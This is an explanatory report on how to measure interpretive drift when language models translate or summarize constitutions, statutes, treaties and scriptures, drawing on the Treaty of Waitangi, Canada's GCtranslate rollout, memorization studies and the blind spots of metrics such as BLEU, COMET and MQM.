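# Measuring interpretive drift when language models translate or summarize normative texts

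## What interpretive drift is, and how it differs from error

Normative texts, such as constitutions, statutes, treaties and scriptures, state what people or institutions must, may or ought to do. Many readers know these texts only through a rendering (a translation, paraphrase, simplification or summary). Interpretive drift is a change between source and rendering in what the text requires, permits, values or leaves open. Human translators have always caused some drift, but large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce renderings for anyone who asks. How to measure drift and tell whether it favors particular values is therefore now a practical question.

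### A treaty in two texts

New Zealand's founding document, the Treaty of Waitangi, shows how drift can arise in human translation. Captain William Hobson signed it for the British Crown on 6 February 1840, with between 43 and 46 Māori rangatira, or chiefs. Hobson and his secretary had begun the draft in English, and neither man had legal training or much understanding of Māori. At four in the afternoon of 4 February, Hobson took the draft to a missionary, Henry Williams, and asked for a Māori version by the next morning. Williams and his 21-year-old son worked through the night. According to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, the review at nine o'clock changed only one word, after a former British official proposed a better term for the confederation of chiefs. The review did not change the words that New Zealanders have argued over ever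 since.

| | English text | Māori text, in Hugh Kawharu's English translation of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: what the chiefs give | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | "the complete government over their land" (*te kāwanatanga katoa*) |
| Article 2: what the chiefs keep | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other property | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" over lands, villages and treasures (*te tino rangatiratanga*) |
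| Article 2: land sales | The Crown has an "exclusive right of Preemption" | The chiefs will sell land to the Queen at an agreed price, through her agent |
| Article 3: what the Queen promises | Protection, and the rights and privileges of British subjects | Protection, and the same rights and duties of citizenship as the people of England |

"Sovereignty" had no direct equivalent in Māori society, according to *Signing of te Tiriti* by the Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Māori claims against the Crown. So Williams chose *kāwanatanga*, a transliteration of "governance" already in use. Māori readers knew the word from the New Testament, where it described figures such as Pontius Pilate, and they called the Governor of New South Wales "Kawana". A chief could reasonably conclude that Article 1 handed over the work of a governor while Article 2 secured his own authority. Archives New Zealand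 thinks it likely that the signatories expected either to keep power, with Hobson in charge of the settlers, or to share it.

There is a case for each of these choices on its own, but they all shift the meaning in the same direction, so that the chiefs give up less and keep more in the Māori text. The spoken explanation at Waitangi shifted the meaning further. Missionaries emphasized the benefits of signing and the Queen's personal protection, and said little about the restrictions that would follow. By the end of the year more than 500 rangatira had signed, only 39 of them on a sheet with the English text, so nearly all of them had agreed to the treaty as the Māori text expressed it.

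How far a translation or summary has drifted depends on what one thinks the source meant, and not all scholars accept that the two texts conflict. E-Tangata's *Ned Fletcher* reports Fletcher's conclusion, from his doctoral research, that the men who wrote the English text thought sovereignty was compatible with Māori self-government, and that both versions were meant to protect that self-government. If he is right, Williams changed much less than a comparison of the wording suggests, and the apparent conflict comes from how later readers understood the English word "sovereignty".

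The differences still have legal and political effects. The Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975 requires the Tribunal to "decide issues raised by the differences" between the texts. In 2024 a government bill proposed to define the treaty's principles in statute. An estimated 42,000 people marched on Parliament against changes of that kind, according to The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape* (2026), and members voted the bill down in April 2025. In February 2026 Cabinet agreed to replace references to "Te Tiriti o Waitangi" in education law with a reference to both texts. The Waitangi Tribunal (2026) examined that decision in an interim report in May. Whether the law names one text or both affects which promises an official has to read.

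### Error, variation and drift

A hypothetical constitution contains this clause: "Every community may keep its customs, and the State shall take reasonable measures to protect them." A model translates the clause into another language twenty times. The translations appear here in English, and all the numbers are invented.

One version begins "Every community may keep its customs duties". This is plainly an error, because anyone competent in both languages would reject it and no school of interpretation would defend it. Errors that change a right or a duty, such as a lost "not", are also drift, but errors such as a misspelt name change neither.

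Another version reads: "Each community is free to maintain its traditions, and the State must take reasonable steps to safeguard them." This keeps almost none of the original wording, yet the right still belongs to communities, the duty still binds the State, and "reasonable" still leaves a court to decide how much protection is enough. Good translators routinely differ by about this much. This is legitimate variation, and it makes a difference in wording poor evidence of a difference in meaning.

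Now suppose that "shall" becomes "should" in three of the twenty runs, which turns a duty into a recommendation, and "reasonable measures" becomes "all necessary measures" in three others. The remaining fourteen runs preserve the duty. This drift is random because the model weakens the clause as often as it strengthens it, but a reader who receives one of the six altered versions is still misled about what the clause requires.

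Suppose instead that nine runs weaken the duty, one strengthens it and ten leave it unchanged. Drift is systematic when it goes in one direction more often than the other across many texts or runs. If weakening and strengthening were equally likely, ten altered runs would split nine to one or more unevenly by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The result would still apply only to this clause, and a claim about the model would require testing many clauses.

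A lean can also concern values. Suppose a source text gives communities the right to keep their customs, and a model renders it as "Every person may keep the customs of their community." The sentence is fluent and many reviewers would pass it, but it moves the right from the group to the individual. A single case like this is a judgment call. If a model made the same change across a hundred constitutions and rarely made the opposite one, it would be favouring one view of who holds rights, even though a reviewer might find nothing to correct on any single page. Detecting a lean therefore requires counting such choices across many renderings, whereas a close reading of one rendering can expose an error.

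### How a language model translates and summarizes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the output is complete. In a translation the sequence begins with the user's instruction and the source text. If *x* stands for that beginning and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole rendering is a product:

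P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each word the model chooses affects the words that follow. Once it has written "should", a milder continuation becomes more likely. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and they generate that reasoning the same way. They also generate summaries this way, but a summary must leave out most of the source, so the model's probabilities also determine which duties and exceptions it keeps.

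Random drift arises because the software usually draws the next token partly by chance, so two runs on the same clause can diverge at one small word. Systematic drift would have to come from the probabilities themselves, which developers set in two stages.

In pre-training, the first stage, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. A model translating *kāwanatanga* into English divides its probability among "government", "governance", "sovereignty" and other candidates, and the division reflects how the writers of the training text used those words. If most of them wrote within one legal tradition, the model will tend to use that tradition's concepts as the default equivalents. The translation scholar Biel (2026) notes in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* that quality varies with how much training data there is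 and how representative it is, and that legal systems with few texts remain especially difficult.

Post-training is the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. Then people, or other models working from written principles, compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. When people make the comparisons, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

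Raters' preferences could enter at this point. Those who like clear answers may reward a rendering that settles a vague term, and those who dislike harsh language may reward one that softens a command. Biel warns, citing other scholars, that RLHF may introduce political, cultural or institutional biases. This warning is a reason to look for bias, but it is far from a measurement of it. Post-training also works against drift, because it enables a model to obey a request to preserve every "shall" and "may". Which effect is stronger in a given model is an empirical question.

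Evidence about older neural translation engines may not hold for general-purpose language models, or vice versa. Biel cites findings that language models use terminology less consistently than dedicated translation engines, but also a study that found the reverse. She is more definite that fluent, professional-sounding output creates an "illusion of quality" and makes people more willing to accept its content.

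### Why normative texts are hard cases

Changing "must take account of" to "must consider" matters little in an ordinary news story, but a legal dispute can be entirely about such a phrase. These phrases convey a clause's deontic force, which is whether it states an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or a recommendation, and how strongly.

For example, New Zealand's Parliament has over several decades told officials to "honour" the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, "give effect to" them, "have regard to" them or "take into account" the principles. The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, listed these wordings in 1News' *'Prejudice': Tribunal finds reforms breach multiple Treaty principles* (2026). In February 2026 Cabinet decided to change such provisions across 18 statutes, repealing some and limiting others to no more than "take into account". In an urgent report of 31 July, the Waitangi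 Tribunal (2026) found that the decision itself breached treaty principles and that the changes, if enacted, could lead to poorer health and environmental outcomes for Māori. Goldsmith denied that the reform weakens any obligation and said that the government wanted consistency.

In August, Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects tribunal call to halt treaty clause review* (2026) reported that ministers were continuing the review. By mid-September, Tukaki's *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (2026), a piece strongly critical of the government, counted three new bills aimed at treaty references. A summarizer that rendered all four phrases as "must consider the treaty" would hide from its readers a distinction that a government needed a Cabinet decision and legislation to change.

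A second difficulty is that drafters are often vague on purpose. Biel draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described law as open-textured, meaning that it contains flexible terms so that judges can apply it to cases nobody foresaw. A translator who replaces one such term, "reasonable measures", with "police protection and funding" makes the sentence clearer but takes a decision away from the courts. Clarifying the wording in this way can improve assembly instructions but damage a constitution. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model settles on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. Biel sees a standing tension between the flexibility of legal terms and the accuracy that legal work demands, since even a minor shift in meaning can alter someone's rights.

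Some terms also have no counterpart to translate into. Ann Marie Boulanger, who teaches legal translation at McGill University, writes in Our Languages' *Machine translation and AI in legal translation* (2026) that Canada has both common law and civil law, each with its own concepts, and that machine translation often confuses the two. Her post is an opinion piece with no test results, but she describes the same problem Williams faced with "sovereignty".

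Communities that live by these texts also disagree about what they mean. Translators have rendered *tino rangatiratanga* as "chieftainship", "self-determination" and "absolute sovereignty", and each choice supports a different account of what the Crown owes Māori. Until the 1970s, historians who noticed differences between the Māori and English texts of the treaty still gave primacy to the English one. Today many New Zealanders refer only to the Māori text. A researcher who measures drift against either side's preferred reading is taking a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

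Value pluralism is the view that there are several legitimate values, which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. The invented clause contains one such conflict, because protecting a community's customs can limit the freedom of members who want to abandon them. For a pluralist, a translation or summary that regularly favours either the community or the individual settles a question that readers were entitled to debate. People who think there is one correct ranking also have a reason to object, because the reader asked what the text requires and received someone else's view of what it should require.

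### Where governments already use AI translation

Among governments that have made their use of AI translation public, Canada has gone furthest. Its federal Translation Bureau built GCtranslate, an AI tool that translates government texts between English and French, using Canadian data that the bureau manages. Seven departments and agencies tried it first. The minister responsible announced its deployment across the government on 18 June 2026, according to *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (Government of Canada, 2026). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes it the default AI translation tool for federal institutions that have access to it. The Secretariat will reassess that requirement within two years.

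By 30 June, 69 federal organizations could use GCtranslate, and it had translated about 380 million words. The Government of Canada's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* reports that professional translators had translated about 253 million words as of 31 March, 43 million of them for Parliament. The two counts have different end dates and are not strictly comparable, but the machine's share is clearly large. About 93 percent of the professionals' work was from English into French. If the same is true of GCtranslate, French speakers will encounter most of any drift it produces.

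The bureau does not recommend the tool for everything. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* teaches staff to involve a professional wherever a mistake could lead to legal action, endanger someone or violate language rights. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation*, from the prototype stage, lists acts, regulations and orders among the documents in which errors could have serious consequences. But the bureau plans to shed 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). Its business plan cites falling demand as departments turn to free online tools and AI. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, responded that a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors.

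In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of errors in GCtranslate's first six months. An error count cannot show whether the tool's translations consistently shift meaning in one direction. A professional reviewer will catch an error such as "customs duties", but someone who checks one document at a time cannot see that nine renderings in twenty weaken a duty.

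International institutions adopted machine translation earlier, with older technology. Biel cites a 2023 survey of 474 respondents at 24 institutions in which about 80 percent used neural machine translation for legal texts. Such translators mostly treat the output as a suggestion and edit it selectively, especially when the document is legally binding.

In the United States the official advice is less settled. An executive order of March 2025 made English the official language. The Justice Department followed it with a memo that urged agencies to cut multilingual services it deemed "non-essential" and recommended technology for the remaining translations. The memo called for "responsible" AI but gave little detail on how agencies should handle the risks, according to a NextGov report excerpted in beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at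 all*. Older federal guidance is stricter. *Introduction to translation technology*, on the government's Digital.gov site, advises agencies to have a competent human translator check every translation. That advice is based partly on an executive order from 2000 about access for people with limited English, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. AI-written bill summaries have also been tried in Congress.

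## Choosing the texts, the baseline and the number of runs

An experimenter testing whether GCtranslate, or any other model, leans in one direction must first choose which texts to give it. The texts people care about most, such as the Bible or the United States Constitution, can give misleading results because they probably appear many times in the model's pre-training data, often beside a published translation. A model that reproduces a memorized translation also reproduces the translator's drift, which the experimenter could mistake for the model's own tendency.

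### Famous, obscure and new texts

Models can recognize a text they have memorized even in languages in which it has never been published. For *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) matched passages from 20 English books with the published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, and machine-translated them into six languages with no published version, including Yoruba and Tahitian. They then asked models for the title and author. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got both right for 92 percent of the English passages, 83 percent of the published translations and 69 percent of the machine translations. The models scored close to zero on books published in 2024, which were probably too recent to be in the training data.

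Models recognize a book more easily than they recite it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to fill in a character's blanked-out name, it was right 39 percent of the time in English and 6 percent in the new translations. Accuracy in the first test also depended heavily on names. Across all models, it fell from 36.5 to 6.7 percent on the new translations when the names were removed.

Scripture is especially likely to be in models' training data. *MargEmbed-Akan* (2026) used the Bible to test how well models match passages in Twi, a language of Ghana, with their English translations. It notes that all the models may have been trained on parts of the Bible, because the text is widely available online.

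Training a model on a source text together with its translation seems to inflate test scores the most. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models of one and eight billion parameters and deliberately added test translations to the training data. Paired texts raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference translation. On average, the larger model's scores were inflated two and a half times as much as the smaller model's. Training on only the source or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects. A constitution published online with its translation in a facing column is therefore a riskier test text than one whose translation is in a separate book.

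Rewording the source does not reliably prevent recall. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Bloomz, a model trained on a well-known set of test translations, with a Llama model as an uncontaminated control. Bloomz often produced the stored translation even from a paraphrased source. Its BLEU score fell by 10 to 20 points when the researchers replaced every name in the source, and they propose this replacement as a probe for memorization. But the control also lost about 10 points, presumably because the reference translation still contained the old names, so only a loss beyond the control's is evidence of memorization.

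Before using a passage, a researcher can check whether the model has memorized it by asking the model to identify it, fill in a missing name and continue it from the first half. Newer models may have memorized more than the ones in these experiments, so the researcher has to repeat the check on the model under test.

The alternative is to use obscure texts, but these have their own confound. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) compared two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen, one with two published English translations and one with none. Three commercial models from 2025 translated ten passages of each, and experts deducted points for errors according to severity. The previously translated work averaged 95.2 out of 100 and the untranslated one 79.9.

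The untranslated work is a collection of drug recipes, and two passages full of rare ingredients account for most of that difference, which could otherwise be mistaken for a large effect of memory. Without them, the work's average rises to 91.4. The remaining evidence for memory is in the wording. With the three hardest passages removed, the expert scores differed by only about two points, but overlap with the human references was still 47 percent lower for the untranslated work. The researchers call this consistent with memorization but not proof of it. The untranslated work also had only one reference translation to match, which may have widened the gap in overlap.

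Famous and obscure passages should therefore be about equally hard. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) shows how to estimate difficulty before translation. Its index for Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, rises with rare words and rare letter sequences and falls with stock formulas and similarity to other passages. When language models graded a sample of 3,000 translated passages for errors, those with a higher index failed more often. Someone testing statutes could build a similar index and pair each famous clause with an obscure one of similar score.

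A text's fame among readers also doesn't show how much of it a model has stored, so a model may have stored little of a scripture that millions of people know by heart. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) asked three models to write stories under well-known titles. All three reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", but their stories for five titles from the Urdu canon had almost no plot in common with the originals.

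Newly written clauses avoid the memory problem and give researchers control that existing texts don't. A researcher can write a clause that gives a right to "every community", write a twin that gives it to "every person", and see whether the model changes the first into the second more often than the reverse. But no court has applied an invented clause and nobody has lived under it, so experts have less evidence for judging what it means.

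I expect most good studies to mix famous, obscure and new texts. Testing famous texts shows what readers receive, whether the model composes the wording or recalls it. If the output leans toward one interpretation for famous texts but not for matched obscure and new ones, the likely cause is the model's memory of an existing translation.

### Laws with more than one authentic text

Courts in the European Union, Switzerland and Hong Kong must treat two or more language versions of the same law as equally authoritative. If a model translates a Swiss statute from German into French, a researcher can compare the result with the equally binding French text. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane et al., 2025) contains more than 180,000 aligned pairs of Swiss laws, court summaries and press releases. Its English versions of the laws make a poor baseline because they are not legally binding and the lawyers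 on the research team found them occasionally less precise.

Equally authoritative versions of a law can differ in meaning, and legal systems have rules for such cases. Under section 10B of the *Interpretation and General Clauses Ordinance*, which the Hong Kong Legislative Council added in 1987, courts presume that the English and Chinese texts have the same meaning. If a comparison shows a difference that the ordinary rules of interpretation do not resolve, courts adopt "the meaning which best reconciles the texts" in view of the law's purpose.

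EU law has 24 official languages, and all the language versions are equally authentic and presumed equivalent, as Somssich (2025) explains in *Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Validating Language Policy Choices*. She points to the "pyjama cases" of the 1990s, customs disputes which showed that even everyday words for nightwear do not cover the same things in every language. The Court of Justice had already settled its general approach to diverging versions in *Bouchereau* (1977). No version prevails automatically, and judges look to the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

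Known divergences between official language versions make a useful test. Suppose the German version of a rule covers more garments than the French one. A faithful French translation of the German text should then differ from the official French text. A model that produces the official wording has either memorized it or removed the difference, and a researcher who scored the output against the official text would give this mistranslation a high score.

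It also helps to know how the versions were produced. According to *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), Canadian drafters either translate a statute or write both versions together. The paper gives the English word "any" as an example of a term that makes the two versions ambiguous because it has no exact equivalent. When drafters write both versions together, neither text is the source. In Hong Kong, by contrast, a Legislative Council paper describes how government drafters wrote Chinese texts for older English-only statutes, and how the Governor in Council then declared the Chinese texts authentic. Those texts began as translations and may contain drift of their own.

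These laws have two drawbacks. Governments publish the versions side by side online, the kind of paired exposure that inflated scores most in the experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues. Recent versions may also be partly machine-translated. Translators at the EU's Court of Justice have received suggestions from the Commission's eTranslation and the commercial product DeepL Pro since 2019, as Clément-Wilz, de Laforcade and Cennamo (2025) report in *Translation in the European Union*. Older texts are less likely to be machine-translated but more likely to have been memorized by a model, so it makes sense to report results for older and recent texts separately.

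### What to compare a rendering with

A researcher has four main baselines to choose from, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The source alone | Whether a duty, permission or exception survived | Whether a competent human would have made the same change |
| One human version | How far the model departs from a trusted rendering | Whether the departure is drift or legitimate variation |
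| Several human versions | Whether the model falls outside the range of human disagreement | Whether the human translators share a lean |
| Human edits of the same text | Whether the model shifts meaning more than people do when given the same task | Whether the people's edits respect the source |

Comparison with the source is the most direct of these baselines, and every study of normative texts needs it. Researchers used it to look for changed values in GPT-3's summaries. For translation, it requires judges who read both languages well, and it doesn't show how much of the drift is inherent in translation.

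A single human version is easy to obtain and often the only one available, but any automatic score against it will be higher when the output resembles that one translator's work. Metzger and Phophichit (2026) argue in *PaliBench* that, for texts with several legitimate readings, such scoring is biased toward the scholarly tradition that produced the reference, and they used three translators of the Pali canon instead. Several versions are most useful when the translators worked independently. For example, three Bible translations that all revise the same older one share many of its choices.

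Human edits are a suitable baseline for paraphrase and simplification, where no official version exists. Researchers have compared human and model edits of the same essays. The people and the model must receive the same instruction, or the comparison will mostly measure the difference between the instructions.

For a claim about values, the strongest practical baseline is usually the source text plus several human translations or summaries of it. Researchers can compare the model's output with the source to see what changed, then with the human versions to see whether the change is unusual.

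### The wording of the request

A bare request, such as "Translate this into French", is closest to what ordinary users type, so it measures the drift most readers would encounter. A strict request might add: "Keep every obligation, permission and exception exactly as strong as in the source, and leave vague terms vague." If drift disappears under the strict request, the model can preserve the meaning but does not do so by default. If drift persists, better instructions of that kind will not remove it.

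Published studies fall at different points on this range. Niklaus and colleagues used little more than a request to translate. Zainaldin and colleagues told the models to act as classical philologists and preserve technical terminology, and they printed the full prompt so that others could repeat the test. Two studies that find different amounts of drift may differ only in their prompts.

When a user asks a model to simplify a text, the output has to be judged by a different standard, because the user has asked for some loss. Plain-language guides recommend replacing "shall" with "must", for example, so a model that does this has not weakened the text, but a model that drops an exception has changed the rule. A fair baseline is a set of simplifications that people wrote of the same clause for the same audience.

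The amount of context matters too. Metzger and Phophichit gave their models each passage without the surrounding discourse, and they acknowledge that human translators work with the whole discourse. In a statute, section 2 may define a word used in section 40. A model given only section 40 may then get the word wrong because it lacks the definition, not because of its values.

### How many runs

Because a model's output varies from run to run, one rendering per clause gives little evidence of how often a reader would receive a distorted one. Zainaldin and colleagues produced each translation only once and list this among their study's limitations.

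Suppose a model reverses a clause, turning "shall" into "shall not", in one run out of six on average. The probability that six independent runs all miss the reversal is

(5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33

so a third of such experiments would find nothing wrong. A researcher needs 17 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one reversal. If the true rate is one in twenty, the number rises to 59.

Suppose six runs produce one reversal. The estimated reversal rate is 17 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval is 0.4 to 64 percent. At a true rate of 0.4 percent, six runs would produce at least one reversal only 2.5 percent of the time, and at 64 percent, the chance of one or none would also be 2.5 percent. Every rate in between is compatible with the result. Ten reversals in 60 runs give the same estimate with a much narrower interval, 8 to 29 percent.

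The true reversal rate can be above zero even when no run shows a reversal. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest plausible rate, which is close to 3/*n* for larger *n*. Twenty runs without a reversal are therefore compatible with a rate of about 15 percent, and 300 with a rate of about 1 percent. With only six runs, 3/*n* gives 50 percent, while the exact figure is 39 percent.

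A claim about a model's general tendency needs many clauses, and more runs of the same clauses cannot replace them. Suppose half of all clauses never drift and the other half drift in a third of runs, so that the overall rate is one in six. With 600 renderings, ten clauses run 60 times each would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points, because the estimate depends heavily on which ten clauses are sampled. A hundred clauses run six times each would reduce the standard error to about 2.2 points. A claim about one important clause, however, needs many runs of that clause.

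The runs should also use the settings that readers use. Developers let users of their programming interfaces set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs produce nearly identical outputs, so their agreement doesn't show how much outputs vary at the settings readers ordinarily use.

### Who judges, and how far they agree

Judges who know which rendering came from a machine may look harder for faults in it. Zainaldin and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled the translations before their experts saw them. In a study of values, the judges should also not know which direction of drift the researcher expects. Blinding works less well on famous texts, because a reader who knows a scripture in translation will recognize verses from that translation.

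At least two people should label each rendering independently, so that the researcher can report how far they agree. Raw percentages flatter the result when most clauses are unchanged. Say that two annotators each mark 10 of 100 clauses as changed, but only five of those are the same clauses. They agree on 90 of the 100, yet they agree on only a third of the 15 clauses that either of them marked. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement observed, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

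α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the example it is about 0.45. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.8 as the level for firm conclusions and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones.

Legal experts can fall well short of that. In the Swiss study, two experts scored each translation from 0 to 100 under rules they had agreed on in advance, and alpha was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for the summaries of court decisions. The two scores were identical in almost half the cases and less than 30 points apart in 92 percent, but differences of that size could still easily hide a model's lean of a few points.

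Experts can agree on a single label through discussion. For the Galen translations, at least two experts marked each passage and then met to settle every difference. However, the final labels no longer show where competent readers disagreed. For normative texts that disagreement is evidence, because a change on which experts split may be a legitimate reading. Researchers should keep the first, independent labels and publish them beside the agreed ones. Metzger checked 3,000 labels made by language models against 500 of his own, which is a sensible way to save work, but one person's labels cannot show how often a second expert would disagree.

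Finding that second expert can be difficult. Metzger and Phophichit relied on published translations partly because few scholars know Pali well, and fewer still can also judge fine points of English wording. For living traditions, the expert needs subject knowledge as well as fluency in the language. A bilingual reader without legal training may not notice that "take into account" is weaker than "give effect to". A lawyer who knows *te Tiriti* only in English cannot say what *rangatiratanga* conveys to Māori readers.

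If a community is divided over a text, the panel should include judges from more than one side. It also helps to ask each judge both whether they would choose a given rendering and whether a competent person could defend it. A Catholic and a Protestant may disagree on the first question for almost every contested verse and still agree on most answers to the second.

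## What standard translation and summary scores detect and miss

A panel of lawyers or scholars can read a few hundred renderings, but a test for systematic drift may need thousands, so researchers use automatic scores. Developers designed most of these scores to compare how well systems translate or summarize. A score can do that well and still miss a changed right or duty in a particular rendering.

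Two clauses from an invented constitution will show how each kind of score behaves.

> **Assembly clause.** Everyone may assemble peacefully. The law may restrict this right to protect public safety.
>
> **Police clause.** The police may not disperse an assembly unless it becomes violent.

One summary of the assembly clause reads "Everyone may assemble peacefully." Another reads "The law may restrict assemblies for public safety." The source supports both, but the first stresses liberty and the second stresses order. Two simple translation errors could change what the police clause allows. If a translation omits "not", it lets the police break up a peaceful crowd. If it omits "unless it becomes violent", it forbids them to break up a riot.

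### Word overlap

BLEU, long the standard score for machine translation, counts how many of the output's words also occur in a human reference translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares, then

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*B* is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output (length *c*) is at least as long as the reference (length *r*), and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. Suppose the reference translation is the police clause as printed above. Three candidate translations then get the following scores, calculated without punctuation and multiplied by 100.

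| Candidate | What happened | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "The police may disperse an assembly unless it becomes violent." | Negation dropped | 71 |
| "The police may not disperse an assembly." | Exception dropped | 56 |
| "Officers must not break up a gathering unless it turns violent." | Meaning kept | 0 |

The translation that reverses the rule scores highest, because all ten of its words and eight of its nine word pairs are in the reference. The correct one scores zero because it has no run of three words in common with the reference. (Common software adds a small amount to empty counts and would give it a few points.)

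ROUGE, the equivalent for summaries, is usually the share of the reference summary's words that the new summary contains. If the reference is "Everyone may assemble peacefully, but the law may restrict this for public safety", the summary "Everyone may assemble peacefully" matches four of its 13 words, or 31 percent. "The law may restrict assembly for public safety" matches seven, or 54 percent. The restriction scores higher only because it takes more words to state, and researchers studying values could mistake that difference for a finding.

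Errors in the reference also affect both scores. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) point out in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that a reference summary may contain things that are not in the source, and that repeating them then raises a model's ROUGE score.

### Embedding similarity and learned scores

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning as a point in space. Multilingual embedding models place a sentence and its translation close together, so a researcher can compare a rendering directly with a source in another language. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *u* and *v*:

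cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore applies this measure word by word, pairing each word of one text with the most similar word of the other and averaging the similarities. Synonyms such as "assembly" and "gathering" count as near matches, which fixes the worst fault of BLEU. The missing "not" in the police clause still barely lowers the score, because the other ten words match almost perfectly.

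Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues measured how often embedding similarity scores miss a single small error in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (August 2026). They took 1,850 English sentences, each with a correct Greek translation, and made a copy of each translation with one planted error. A model succeeded if it scored the correct translation as closer to the English than the altered copy. The best of five embedding models succeeded in 89.3 percent of cases. The models were better at catching explicit changes of fact or vocabulary than errors in tense or in what a pronoun refers to.

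That test is easier than a drift researcher's task because it included the correct translation for comparison. A researcher who has only a model's translation and a similarity score of 0.93 can't tell whether a synonym or a missing "not" lowered the score.

COMET and its successors learn from people's ratings. A neural network converts the source *s*, the translation *t* and the reference *r* into numbers and computes a predicted rating *f*(*s*, *t*, *r*). Developers train it on translations that people have rated, adjusting it to shrink the squared difference between the prediction and the human rating *q*:

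(*f*(*s*, *t*, *r*) − *q*)²

COMETKiwi needs no reference translation, so it can score a translation of a text that nobody has translated before. xCOMET also marks the words it treats as errors. Google's MetricX-25 starts from a much larger language model and learns from ratings collected between 2015 and 2023.

Training of this kind helps. COMETKiwi scored the correct Greek translation higher in 94.5 percent of the pairs, and it was much better than the embedding models at detecting when a translation had swapped who did what to whom. But it did worse than those models on numbers and much worse on dates and times, which is a serious weakness for anyone checking deadlines or voting thresholds in a statute.

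Omissions are another weak point. *M²PO* (2025) tested scores on translations with known errors and found that the reliability of two learned scores, xCOMET and a large version of COMETKiwi, fell by about 11 points when the test included partial omissions. A dropped exception is a partial omission, and the remaining sentence is usually fluent. In *Remedy-R* (2025), xCOMET scores averaged 73.8 out of 100 for empty translations and 82 for outputs that merely copied the source. Researchers should therefore remove blank and untranslated outputs before averaging scores.

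The closest evidence on scripture-like texts comes from Classical Chinese, whose canon includes the sayings of Confucius. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues altered machine translations one detail at a time. They made 1,031 flawed versions, with changes such as turning a duke into a king, removing the subject of a sentence or replacing "he" with "I", and 334 harmless variations, such as a different spelling of a name. Every metric reliably scored a translation above the same words in shuffled order. Every metric also missed some types of small error, though MetricX-24 did best overall on the small alterations. These metrics can therefore filter out garbled translations, but a high score is weak evidence that a translation of a normative text is free of interpretive drift.

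### Error marking by people

Many researchers treat expert error marking as the standard against which to judge automatic scores. Under the most common scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator marks the words where each error occurs, names the type of error and calls it minor or major. The usual score is

MQM = −(minor errors) − 5 × (major errors)

A newer scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), skips the types and ends with an overall rating from 0 to 100.

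An annotator would presumably mark both errors in the police clause as major, so each translation would score −5, even though one error removes protection from a peaceful crowd and the other gives protection to a violent one. MQM totals measure the number and severity of errors but not their direction, so two models that tend to err in opposite directions could have the same average. Researchers can recover the direction from the individual marks if annotators also record how each error changed the rule.

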